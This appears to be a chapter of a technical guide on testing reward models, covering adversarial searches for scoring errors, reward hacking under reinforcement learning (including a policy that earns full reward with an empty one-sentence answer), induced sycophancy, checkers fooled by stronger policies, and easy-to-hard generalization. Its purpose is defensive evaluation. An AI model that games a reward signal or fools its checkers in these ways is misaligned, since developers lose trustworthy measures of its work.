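Ordinary training finds a reward model's errors only if the policy happens to encounter them, but a tester can also search for them deliberately. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched in three stages for errors in process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution.

They began by editing existing solutions. Rewording them hardly changed the scores, which is the desired result. A solution can't be judged without its question, but removing the question lowered the average score by only 0.07 for a Qwen model and 0.20 for a Skywork model, on a scale from 0 to 1. This stage requires no optimization, and a tester can run it on any reward model that accepts text.

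Next, they used the reward model's gradients to search for a string of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to competition problems. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised the average for eight flawed solutions to other problems from 0.31 to 0.92, so the weakness was not specific to the first eight. For the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the average rose only to 0.35. For the Qwen model, even the best string the search found lowered the score.

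Finally, Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small policy on the scores of the two reward models at the extremes. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence announcing a step-by-step solution and then stop. The Qwen model checks for the first wrong step, and an answer with no mathematics has no wrong steps. This model had resisted the gradient search but failed faster under ordinary training, so a failed search is evidence only about the kind of answer that the search could produce.

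The problems were probably too hard for this policy, which had 1.5 billion parameters and solved hardly any of them at the start. It may have been able to earn more reward only by exploiting the reward models' errors, so the experiment doesn't show how the same reward models behave on problems that a policy can solve. A control policy trained on correct answers would have helped to show whether the problems were too hard. But the high scores for wrong and empty answers are errors however hard the problems were.

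Tiwari and colleagues also estimated how much of the increase came from style. They had a language model reword the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score under the Skywork model fell from 0.64 to 0.47, while the untrained policy had scored 0.25. Rewording therefore removed 0.17 of the 0.39 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better mathematics, because rewording would not remove elaborate but wrong reasoning.

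*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches for failures that sound natural. It starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step, the method considers the policy's most probable next tokens, to keep the text fluent, and favours those that the reward model scores highly. The result should be a readable bad answer with a high score. A tester with partial ground truth can check that the answer is bad instead of assuming it from the way the policy was trained.

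In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two networks together. The Hacker is a policy that searches for errors in the reward model, and the Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer earned its score legitimately. The Hacker gets a reward for high scores and a penalty when the Auditor detects it, so it has to keep finding less obvious errors. A KL penalty keeps its text readable. A Hacker trained only to cheat on programming tasks also became 22.5% more likely to agree with users who were wrong, so an error found in one subject is a reason to test others.

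The answers the Hacker found also helped repair the reward model. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary PPO raised the rate at which the policy gave in to mistaken users from 34.1% to 67.6%. After Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, PPO raised the rate only to 43.1%. But they identify bad answers partly by where those answers fall in the reward model's own internal space, which is not independent evidence of quality. Where the truth is available, the tester should use it to label the answers.

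### Errors that the curves don't reveal

If the two curves never diverge, the reward model may be good, or the optimizer may have been too weak. An answer that the policy gives with probability p appears among n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires n to be about 3/p. Best-of-1,000 sampling therefore has a 95% chance of including an answer only if the policy gives it more often than about 1 time in 330. Even for best-of-60,000, the answer must be more common than about 1 in 20,000. Fluri and colleagues' worst cases involve answers that may be much rarer.

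A more capable policy may also find errors that a weaker one missed. Gao and colleagues saw little sign of this when they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tested only two sizes and caution that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the formulas may not hold for stronger ones. McKinney and colleagues cite experiments with hand-written rewards in which larger policies sometimes earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. The stress test should therefore use a policy at least as capable as the one the developer will train, and the developer should repeat it when that policy changes.

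The curves also stay together if the gold model makes the same mistakes as the reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still had problems with length, flattery of the user and overconfidence. If the gold model and the reward model both overrate confident answers, a policy that becomes more overconfident will raise both scores. Beigi and colleagues describe a similar weakness in methods that look for errors by comparing two reward models, because two models trained on the same data may agree on a bad answer.

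Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a Llama-based gold model to test reward models built on Qwen3, but models from different families can still share biases from human preferences. A more direct check is to have people or a program score some of the optimized answers. The most useful answers to check come from the starting policy, the apparent peak and the strongest optimization tested. If the gold score rises between the last two groups while the independent scores fall, the real peak came earlier than the one on the gold curve.

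## Whether success on easy tasks carries over to hard ones

All the checks so far use tasks for which the tester has partial ground truth. Good results on these tasks are evidence about other tasks only if the two groups are alike in relevant ways, and tasks with known answers are not a random sample of all tasks.

### Why tasks with known answers are a biased sample

A tester can usually check the answer to a task because a program can compare a short answer with a reference, or because qualified people have already solved the task. Such tasks tend to be easier. Multiple-choice questions, for example, are easy to mark, but the options also make them easier to answer. When Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, removed the options from questions whose answers were equations, matrices and similar objects, language models' scores fell by 10–20%.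 Some of the drop came from losing the chance to guess among the options, but the models also could no longer work backwards from them.

*VeriBound* (2026) states the problem formally for process reward models. The training labels come from logic and theorem-proving tasks that formal tools can check, but the model must also score steps in tasks that those tools may not handle. The same split affects testing. If *c* is the share of tasks with known answers, then

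$$\text{overall accuracy} = c \times \text{accuracy on known tasks} + (1-c) \times \text{accuracy on unknown tasks}$$

Suppose the tester knows the answers to 30% of the tasks, and the reward model is right on 90% of those. Its overall accuracy could be anything from 27% to 97%. A larger test set would make the 90% estimate more precise but would hardly narrow that range. To narrow it, the tester has to assume something about how the unknown tasks resemble the known ones.

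A tester might assume that a reward model's accuracy depends only on task difficulty. If the model is right on 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, its accuracy is 90% on a test set where 80% of the tasks are easy. If only 20% of the tasks in use are easy, the tester can reweight the results and expect 75%. Reweighting requires some hard tasks with known answers, and a way to judge the difficulty of tasks whose answers are unknown. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty in *Variation in Verification* by how often 15 language models solved a problem, which requires knowing the answer. They found the same trends with an estimate that doesn't need the answer. But reweighting still fails if checkable and uncheckable tasks of equal difficulty differ in some other way that affects accuracy.

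### Three gaps between the test and the use

The difficulty gap is between easier and harder problems of the same kind, such as school and olympiad mathematics. The task gap is between different kinds of task, such as arithmetic and open-ended conversation. The capability gap arises when the policy is more capable than the person or model that checks its answers. A reward model may generalize across one gap but not another, so a tester should decide which gaps apply to the intended use.

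Experiments that move from easy tasks to hard ones often change other things at the same time. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used more than 500 hours of human labour to mark the steps of solutions to recent, difficult, open-ended mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 at finding errors on an earlier benchmark but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The new problems were harder and more open-ended, and the solutions came from frontier language models. The drop is a clear reason not to extrapolate from the earlier score, but we can't tell from this comparison which change caused it.

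### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can do well on easy tasks by relying on surface cues that happen to correlate with correctness on those tasks. For example, weak policies often contradict themselves, and a reward model can penalize contradictions without following the argument. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to look for surface errors like these and found fewer of them in stronger models' answers. In their case studies, strong models made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it to a wrong answer. A reward model that relied on contradictions could not identify those answers as wrong.

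Checking the explanation as well as the verdict, as Lai and colleagues did, can expose some of these shortcuts. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asked language models to judge proofs in advanced mathematics and to locate the errors. Scoring the verdicts alone substantially overestimated the models' ability, because some correct verdicts came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

Errors in the labels can also create false confidence in a reward model. Suppose human labellers judge 98% of easy answers and 70% of hard answers correctly, and a reward model reproduces their judgements exactly. If the same people label the test set, the reward model scores 100% on both groups, although its true accuracy on the hard answers is 70%.

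### Approval and truth

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) develop a more general version of this worry in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A second model reads the system's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train this second model only on cases where they know the answer.

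At least two rules fit all of that training data. One reports what the system's internal state implies about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude. They agree whenever the camera gives a true picture, but if a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of it, the first rule gives "no" and the second gives "yes".

For a reward model, the corresponding rules are "this answer is right" and "a checker would approve this answer". The two rules give identical scores on tasks where the checker is always right, so a test made up of such tasks can't distinguish them, however large it is or however carefully the tester keeps it out of training. If the checker was fooled and mislabeled a few training examples, the approval rule fits the training data slightly better than the correctness rule.

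The checker can be a person or a program. A reward model trained on the results of code tests could learn to predict whether code passes the tests instead of whether it is correct. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar fault when they stress-tested a process reward model, which rewarded avoiding wrong steps instead of solving the problem. Mirage, the maze reward with a false goal, also matched the true reward almost everywhere the test covered.

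One reply is that training tends to favour simple rules, and reporting the truth may be simpler than modelling a fallible checker. Christiano, Cotra and Xu answer that either could be simpler. If an AI system represents the world very differently from people, translating its knowledge into human terms may be complicated, while predicting what a person would think stays about as complicated as before.

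Another reply is to improve the checker, for example by giving people more time or AI assistance. This helps because the approval rule has to match the truth on every answer that no longer fools the checker. But a capable enough policy might still produce answers that fool an assisted checker.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for a training method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples show what could happen. How often ordinary training produces the approval rule is an empirical question. Their argument shows that perfect accuracy on checkable tasks does not guarantee accuracy everywhere, but it is weak evidence that any particular reward model has learned the wrong rule.

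Whether an answer is checkable depends on who is checking. If the tester knows an answer that the labellers would get wrong, the two rules give different scores, so the test can tell them apart. The tester can create such cases by withholding known answers from the labellers and the reward model. The results still cover only the ways of fooling labellers that the tester was able to include.

### Harder problems of the same kind

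The best argument that success carries over to hard tasks is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Multiplication is enough to confirm the factors of a large number, but finding them may be very hard. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a related result for rewards calculated from a language model's own probabilities. Such a reward can separate right answers from wrong ones even if the language model is barely more likely to produce a right answer than the reference model used in the calculation. The proof constructs such a reward, so it does not show that training would produce one.

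A reward model that has learned to check steps on easy problems should remain useful on hard ones if the hard problems are mostly longer sequences of familiar steps. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu et al., 2024) tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. The researchers trained policies and reward models on levels 1 to 3, then used the reward models on all five.

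The main method was weighted voting, which adds up the reward model's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. It beat ordinary majority voting, and by more on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. Re-ranking 1,024 solutions per problem with the reward model raised a 34-billion-parameter policy to 52.5% on a 500-problem test. Majority voting over 256 solutions had reached at most 46.0% with policies of that size trained on the easy levels.

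This is close to a direct test of the reward model, since the policy does not change, but the votes also contributed to the result. Best-of-n sampling, which relies on the reward model alone, did worse than weighted voting, and Sun and colleagues suggest overoptimization as a possible reason. Weighted voting also requires answers that a program can group together, which rules out essays and most conversation.

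The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter policy started with 12.2% accuracy on the hard levels. Training on problems from all levels, where only the reward model scored the hard ones, raised this to 14.9%. Training on easy problems alone, with a reward for correct final answers, raised it to 14.1%. The published averages imply that the test contained about 262 hard problems, so the difference between 14.1% and 14.9% is about two problems. On another data set, a different algorithm that used the reward model's scores on hard problems reduced accuracy on the hard levels from 14.9% to 10.7%.

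Sun and colleagues also trained reward models on introductory programming problems and used them on harder ones. On 300 interview-level problems, choosing the program the reward model scored highest out of 16 from a 34-billion-parameter policy, instead of one at random, raised the share of fully correct solutions from 3.3% to 10.7%. On 100 competition problems, the share rose from 0% to 3%. The interview result is good evidence of transfer, but three solved competition problems are too few to establish much.

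Later benchmarks measured the judgements directly. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions in which experts had marked the earliest error, if any. They found that process reward models of the time typically failed to generalize beyond GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reports the following scores on ProcessBench, with problems getting harder from left to right. Each score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and correct solutions.

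| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B (reward model) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (reward model) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (reward model) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (judge) | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini (judge) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

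All six models did worse on the olympiad-level sets than on school mathematics, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had almost the same score on GSM8K but were 23 points apart on Omni-MATH. A tester who had only the easy results would have thought them equally good. o1-mini, an early reasoning model, dropped only 11 points, so a large loss is not inevitable. Some of the decline may come from longer solutions, which contain more steps where the error could be.

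Zhou and colleagues examined which mistakes become more common as problems get harder. They had 15 language models judge one another's answers to 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and logical reasoning. On harder problems, the judges accepted correct answers less often, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so a judge that got the problem wrong would reject a correct answer. The judge had made such an error in 39.1% of the mistaken rejections on hard problems.

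The average of the two rates rose steadily with the judge's ability on medium mathematics problems, but levelled off at about 0.65 on hard ones (guessing gives 0.5). The strongest judge in the main comparison was GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, so the plateau may not apply to them.

A comparison can also be hard because the wrong answers are nearly right, even when the task itself is no harder. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to find the one fully correct program among two to five candidates. The wrong programs passed at most half of their tests in training, but 70–90% in the hard comparisons. The best 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 88.0% on ordinary held-out comparisons to 66.8% on the hard ones. Guessing would give 32.1%.

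The transfer was partial and depended heavily on how the model reasoned. A model of the same size that wrote only short explanations was right on 44.2% of the hard comparisons. Training on answers the model generated as it learned made no clear difference on this set, although it helped on the others. A training method that improves ordinary accuracy may therefore leave performance on hard comparisons unchanged.

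### A different kind of task

The task gap is harder to study because open-ended tasks have no agreed answer. Researchers often use an intermediate case, where an answer exists but takes an awkward form. Most mathematical reward models learn from answers that a program can check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested the mathematical reward model AceMath-7B-RM on 750 answers to 250 problems whose answers take an awkward form, and counted an answer as accepted if the model scored it above a threshold.

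| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |
| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |

This tests the reward model itself. The figures imply that accepting every answer would have given an accuracy of about 51%. The reward model's scores clearly carried some information about which answers were right, but it accepted many wrong answers at every threshold. The rule-based checker did better even here, partly because it had access to the reference answer. A developer without reference answers would also have no reliable way to choose the best threshold. Half of the problems were difficult as well as awkward to check, so the result reflects both the difficulty gap and the task gap.

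Tao and colleagues then trained policies with a hybrid reward. The rule-based checker divides answers into right and wrong, and the reward model ranks the answers within each group. With a range of 0.05, for example, answers that fail the check receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and those that pass receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model therefore can't lift a rejected answer above an accepted one, but it still provides a signal when all the answers to a problem pass or all fail.

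After training on easy-to-check problems with a hybrid of a reward model and rules, a policy based on Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 66.3% on two sets of hard-to-check problems, up from 47.1% before. It scored 54.6% when trained with the reward model alone and 57.1% with the rules alone. These results indicate that skills learned on easy-to-check problems carried over to hard-to-check ones, and that the reward model was more useful when the rules limited its errors. They do not measure how well the reward model judged hard-to-check answers, because that run did not train on any. The hybrid's advantage was much smaller on an OctoThinker model, which scored 32.6% with the hybrid, 28.7% with the reward model alone and 30.3% with the rules alone.

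Aggarwal and colleagues compared training on easy-to-check and hard-to-check problems more directly, but they too varied the policy's training rather than the reward model's. Their 32-billion-parameter judge had already learned from hard-to-check problems. With this judge as the reward, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's average score on five mathematics contests rose from 35.2% to 41.2% after training on easy-to-check problems, and to 43.4% after training on hard-to-check ones. With Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model, the average rose to only 37.3% and 36.0%, respectively. The judge was evidently useful on hard-to-check problems, but the experiment can't show that a judge trained only on easy-to-check problems would have been.

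A side experiment in the same paper comes closer to addressing that question. Aggarwal and colleagues used three checkers, all with access to reference answers, to train a policy that initially averaged 13.3% across several benchmarks. The choice of checker barely mattered on contest problems with mostly numerical answers, but it mattered a great deal when the answers were equations, sets or matrices.

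| Checker used as the reward | Policy trained on mostly numerical answers | Policy trained on complex mathematical objects |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, a rule-based program | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| General-Verifier, a small trained model | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large language model | 30.5% | 31.8% |

General-Verifier worked almost as well as the large model on numerical answers but made the policy worse than its starting point on complex ones. A developer who tested it only on numerical answers would have missed this problem. This is evidence against assuming that success carries over, even within mathematics. However, these checkers compare answers with a reference, which is a different task from a reward model's, and the comparison covered only the trained policies.

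*Where and What to Reward?* by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) reports the experiment that goes furthest towards open-ended tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward model was again from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. A language model judged the responses on the two conversation benchmarks.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
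|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, rule-based checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on conversation improved performance on mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics also improved performance on conversation, but by much less than training on conversation did. Yin and colleagues found the same asymmetry with smaller reward models.

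All of these scores measure the policy. The conversation run used conversation prompts, so it gives little evidence of how well the reward model judges competition mathematics. The run with mathematics prompts is more informative, since replacing the rule-based checker with the reward model lowered the policy's score by only 1 point on MATH500 and 1.8 on AIME. But Venkatkrishna and colleagues cite work in which some language models improved even with random rewards, so a better policy does not prove that the reward was accurate. None of the runs tests whether a reward model that is accurate on mathematics is also accurate on conversation, which is what a tester would need to know.

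### Answers from a policy more capable than the checker

Zhou and colleagues paired every judge with every policy, so in many cases the policy was more capable than the judge. Errors from stronger policies were much harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Detection declined in all three subjects and for nearly every judge. Correct answers from strong policies, however, were slightly easier to recognize.

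Easy test tasks can almost completely hide a judge's failure to reject wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers but rejects only 17% of wrong ones, and the policy solves 95% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 95% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 91% | 40% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 96% | 33% |

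The judge behaves the same way on easy and hard tasks. It looks accurate on the easy tasks because it accepts nearly all answers and nearly all of them are right. On the hard tasks, 30% of all answers are right, compared with only 33% of the answers it accepts. A tester should therefore report separately how many right answers and how many wrong answers the reward model accepts, and should use wrong answers from the strongest available policy.

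In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna and colleagues replaced the policies that wrote the programs with stronger ones from the same families, and the accuracy of their 14-billion-parameter model fell only from 88.0% to 83.7%. This seems to contradict the finding about stronger policies, but their comparisons were easy because the wrong programs passed at most half of their tests. Zhou and colleagues did not limit how subtle the errors could be. The two results are compatible if the main danger from a stronger policy is that its mistakes are closer to correct answers. In that case, a reward model that catches a stronger policy's obvious mistakes may still miss its typical ones.

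More encouragingly, Sun and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model could still improve the answers selected from a 34-billion-parameter policy. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model raised its contest average from 35.2% to 38.8% by judging its own answers. It reached 41.9% with an untrained 32-billion-parameter judge from the same family, and additional training as a judge gave no further benefit. The contests are small, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

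*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares four smaller open-source models with two frontier models at judging human-graded proofs of competition problems. The smaller models were up to about 10% less accurate and up to about 25% less consistent. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. A checker can therefore be much smaller than the best available model and still judge nearly as well. Because the study compares checkers with each other, this doesn't mean that either kind of model judges well enough.

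Even strong judges accepted too many invalid proofs in more advanced mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, with 65.1, on a test that required both a correct verdict and correct reasons. The strongest proprietary and open-source models mostly scored between 60 and 65. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't assume that the checker will improve as much as the policy.

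### Where the evidence supports transfer

The evidence that a reward model's success carries over to new tasks is strongest when those tasks differ in difficulty. Reward models trained on easier mathematics and code have helped select better answers to harder problems, and they usually perform well above chance when tested directly on them. But the drop in performance varies too much between models to predict from scores on easy problems alone, so a tester needs results at several difficulty levels, including the hardest level where answers are known.

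There is good evidence that a policy's skills transfer from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, but little evidence that a reward model's accuracy does. *Hybrid Reinforcement* tested this directly, but only within mathematics, and found many false acceptances. Accuracy on checkable tasks is therefore a poor reason to trust a reward model on open-ended ones, where a sample of careful human judgements would be more informative.

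Evidence that success carries over is weakest across the capability gap, where a policy is more capable than its checkers. Weaker checkers can help, particularly when a policy's mistakes are obvious, but the most direct comparison found that error detection fell sharply as policies improved. Human labels are also least likely to reveal failures here. A developer who plans to train a policy beyond the level of its checkers should give very little weight to high accuracy on easy tasks.

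## Testing the step from easy to hard by holding back known answers

A tester can measure the step from easy to hard tasks if some hard tasks have known answers. The tester hides those answers from everyone who builds or tunes the reward model, as if nobody could check those tasks, and reveals them at the end:

1. A keeper, who takes no part in building the reward model, collects tasks with known answers, ranks them by difficulty and locks away the answers to the hardest ones.
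2. The developers train and tune the reward model on the easier tasks only.
3. They freeze it and measure its accuracy on easy tasks held out of training.
4. They write down a predicted accuracy for each harder level, and the lowest accuracy they would accept there.
5. The keeper scores the frozen reward model on the hard tasks and reveals the results.

The written prediction matters because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards. Comparing it with the held-back answers also tests the developers' method of extrapolating, which they will have to rely on when they have no answers to check against.

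The transfer experiment by Sun and colleagues followed part of this design, since it treated the hard levels of MATH as questions without answers. But the researchers made no prediction in advance. They also picked the best version of each policy by its accuracy on a validation set that covered all five levels, so the answers to hard problems had some influence on the results.

### Ranking tasks by difficulty

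The difficulty ranking should not come from the reward model. If the keeper called a task hard whenever the reward model gave right and wrong answers similar scores, tasks on which it scored wrong answers far above right ones would count as easy.

A better measure of difficulty is the solve rate, or how often other language models get the task right. Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem from each of 15 models. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a version that takes less compute, with 32 solutions per physics question from a single model and the questions sorted into four difficulty levels. That ranking depends more on the one model's particular weaknesses.

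Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, avoided sampling altogether by collecting published results for more than 4,000 models on each of six data sets. They fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

$$P(\text{model solves task}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty β in place of the two answers' scores. When every model attempts every task, ranking the tasks by β gives essentially the same order as ranking them by solve rate. The formula is more useful when different models have attempted different tasks. Kordi and colleagues divided each data set into ten levels and checked the ranking on newer models, whose accuracy fell as the levels got harder.

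Length and school grade are poor measures of how hard a task is for a language model. Kordi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between difficulty and answer length on MATH, but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. The correlation between difficulty and the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH. Someone who sorted tasks by length could therefore hold back the answers to many tasks that are easy for language models, and a good result on those would be no evidence about hard tasks.

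Solve rates can't separate the hardest tasks. Tasks on which all 64 attempts fail tie for last place, even though their true solve rates could be anywhere from zero to about 5%. The time experts need to solve these tasks, or to check answers to them, can help rank them. Half the problems in a hard-to-check set used by Tao and colleagues had a solve rate below 5% for Llama-3.1-8B and had also been called difficult by human experts.

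A problem's solve rate measures how hard it is to find the answer, which may differ from how hard it is for a reward model to judge one. Wrong answers from a strong policy are harder to detect, so the same policies should write the answers at every difficulty level, and the proportion of right answers should stay the same. Zhou and colleagues used four right and four wrong answers per problem where they could, but some problems had too few right ones. If experts write the missing answers, the reward model may recognize them by their style.

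### Where to cut and what to hide

The difficulty gap between the visible and hidden tasks should resemble the gap the developers will face when they use the reward model. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned language models on one difficulty level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on distant ones, where some models did worse than before training. The study trained policies rather than reward models, but the result gives reason to doubt that success one level above the hardest visible level predicts success three levels above it. With five levels, hiding the top two leaves three results for fitting a trend and two for checking it.

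Whoever holds the hidden answers should remove reworded copies of the hidden tasks from the training data. Tasks from the same source, such as one contest, should be either all in the training data or all hidden. The language model the reward model is built on may also have seen published answers, so tasks written after its training cutoff are safer. The hidden answers must not influence the choice of checkpoint, prompt or score threshold.

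Hiding the hard questions as well as their answers makes a stricter test, because developers who see the questions could look up the answers or work them out. But the developers may need to see the questions, for example because a policy will train on them. A hidden set works only once, because developers who adjust the reward model after seeing the results and test it again on the same tasks are tuning it on those tasks. The keeper can release the set in parts to allow several tests.

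### An example with five levels

Suppose a reward model chooses between one right and one wrong answer on 200 tasks at each level. The numbers are invented.

| Level | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 96% |
| 2 | | 93% |
| 3 | | 88% |
| 4 (hidden) | 84% | 80% |
| 5 (hidden) | 80% | 69% |

The best straight line through the first three results falls by 4 points per level, which gives the two predictions. If the developers had required at least 75% at every level, they would have expected the reward model to pass. Given the revealed results, they could use it only up to level 4, because at level 5 it makes 31 errors per 100 tasks instead of the predicted 20.

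A single average would have hidden this. The plain average of the five results is 85%, only 3 points below the 88% that the predictions implied, and it would meet an overall requirement of 80%. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. It is 82% with the proportions in MATH, which Sun and colleagues give as roughly 1:2:2:3:3. It could be 91% if 70% of the tasks came from the first two levels and 5% from the last.

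This happened in one of Sun and colleagues' training runs, although the scores there are for a policy, not a reward model. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 28.8% to 29.2%. Accuracy on easy problems rose from 44.1% to 49.6%, but accuracy on hard ones fell by about 4 points.

With 200 tasks per level, the shortfall at level 5 is 11 points with a sampling margin of error of about 11, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The 4-point shortfall at level 4 is within its margin of 8 points. With 1,000 tasks per level, the margins shrink to about 5 points at level 5 and 4 points at level 4. Most of the uncertainty at level 5 comes from the prediction, because extending a line magnifies the errors in the results it is based on.

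Accuracy fell by 3 points from level 1 to level 2 and by 5 from level 2 to level 3. A curve that continued this pattern would predict 81% at level 4 and 72% at level 5, much closer to the truth. But with 200 tasks per level, the curve's margin of error at level 5 is 40 points, so it would have been almost useless as a forecast. And because the curve was chosen after the answers were known, its closer match is not evidence that it will work at level 6.

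Real declines can be much steeper. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a policy trained only on level 1 problems solved 97.5% of level 1 test problems and 32.5% of level 5 test problems. These scores are again for a policy, not a reward model, and the ability to solve problems may decline faster than the ability to judge answers.

### Repeating the stress test at each level

Accuracy on pairs doesn't show how hard a developer can safely optimize against the reward model. After freezing the model, the keeper can run the stress test separately at each difficulty level and find where the true reward peaks. If the results are pooled, gains on easy tasks may hide a fall in true reward on hard ones.

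Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a reason to expect an earlier peak on hard tasks. Best-of-n sampling picks a right answer only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The means matter most when n is small, and the spreads when n is large. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and later falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly the value n* given by

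$$\log n^{*} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

In the five-level example, if the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the 80% accuracy at level 4 implies a gap of 1.52 between the means and an n* of about 100. The 69% accuracy at level 5 implies a gap of 0.89 and an n* of about 5. A loss of 11 points in accuracy therefore makes the turning point come about 20 times sooner. The formula leaves out the share of right answers, which is usually smaller on hard tasks. A smaller share should make the turning point come even sooner. Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough scale, not the exact location of the peak.

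The peak does not always come earlier. In this model, accuracy keeps improving with n if right answers have the larger spread. Lower accuracy may also reduce the benefit of optimization without causing a decline. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), scores that had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth achieved 50.2% of the possible gain at the best of 4,096, with no decline.

Measurements by difficulty level are scarce. Sun and colleagues report the average percentage of tests passed by programs from a 34-billion-parameter policy, selected by a reward model trained on introductory problems only:

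| Problems | One program | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory (100) | 28.5 | 36.3 | 45.9 |
| Interview (300) | 14.5 | 21.3 | 25.8 |
| Competition (100) | 4.4 | 10.5 | 10.0 |

Performance on competition problems stopped improving after four programs and then fell by half a point. This is consistent with an early peak, but so small a drop on 100 problems could easily be chance, and the share of fully correct programs kept rising. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward model, the average on competition problems also rose, from 8.1 with the best of 4 to 11.3 with the best of 16.

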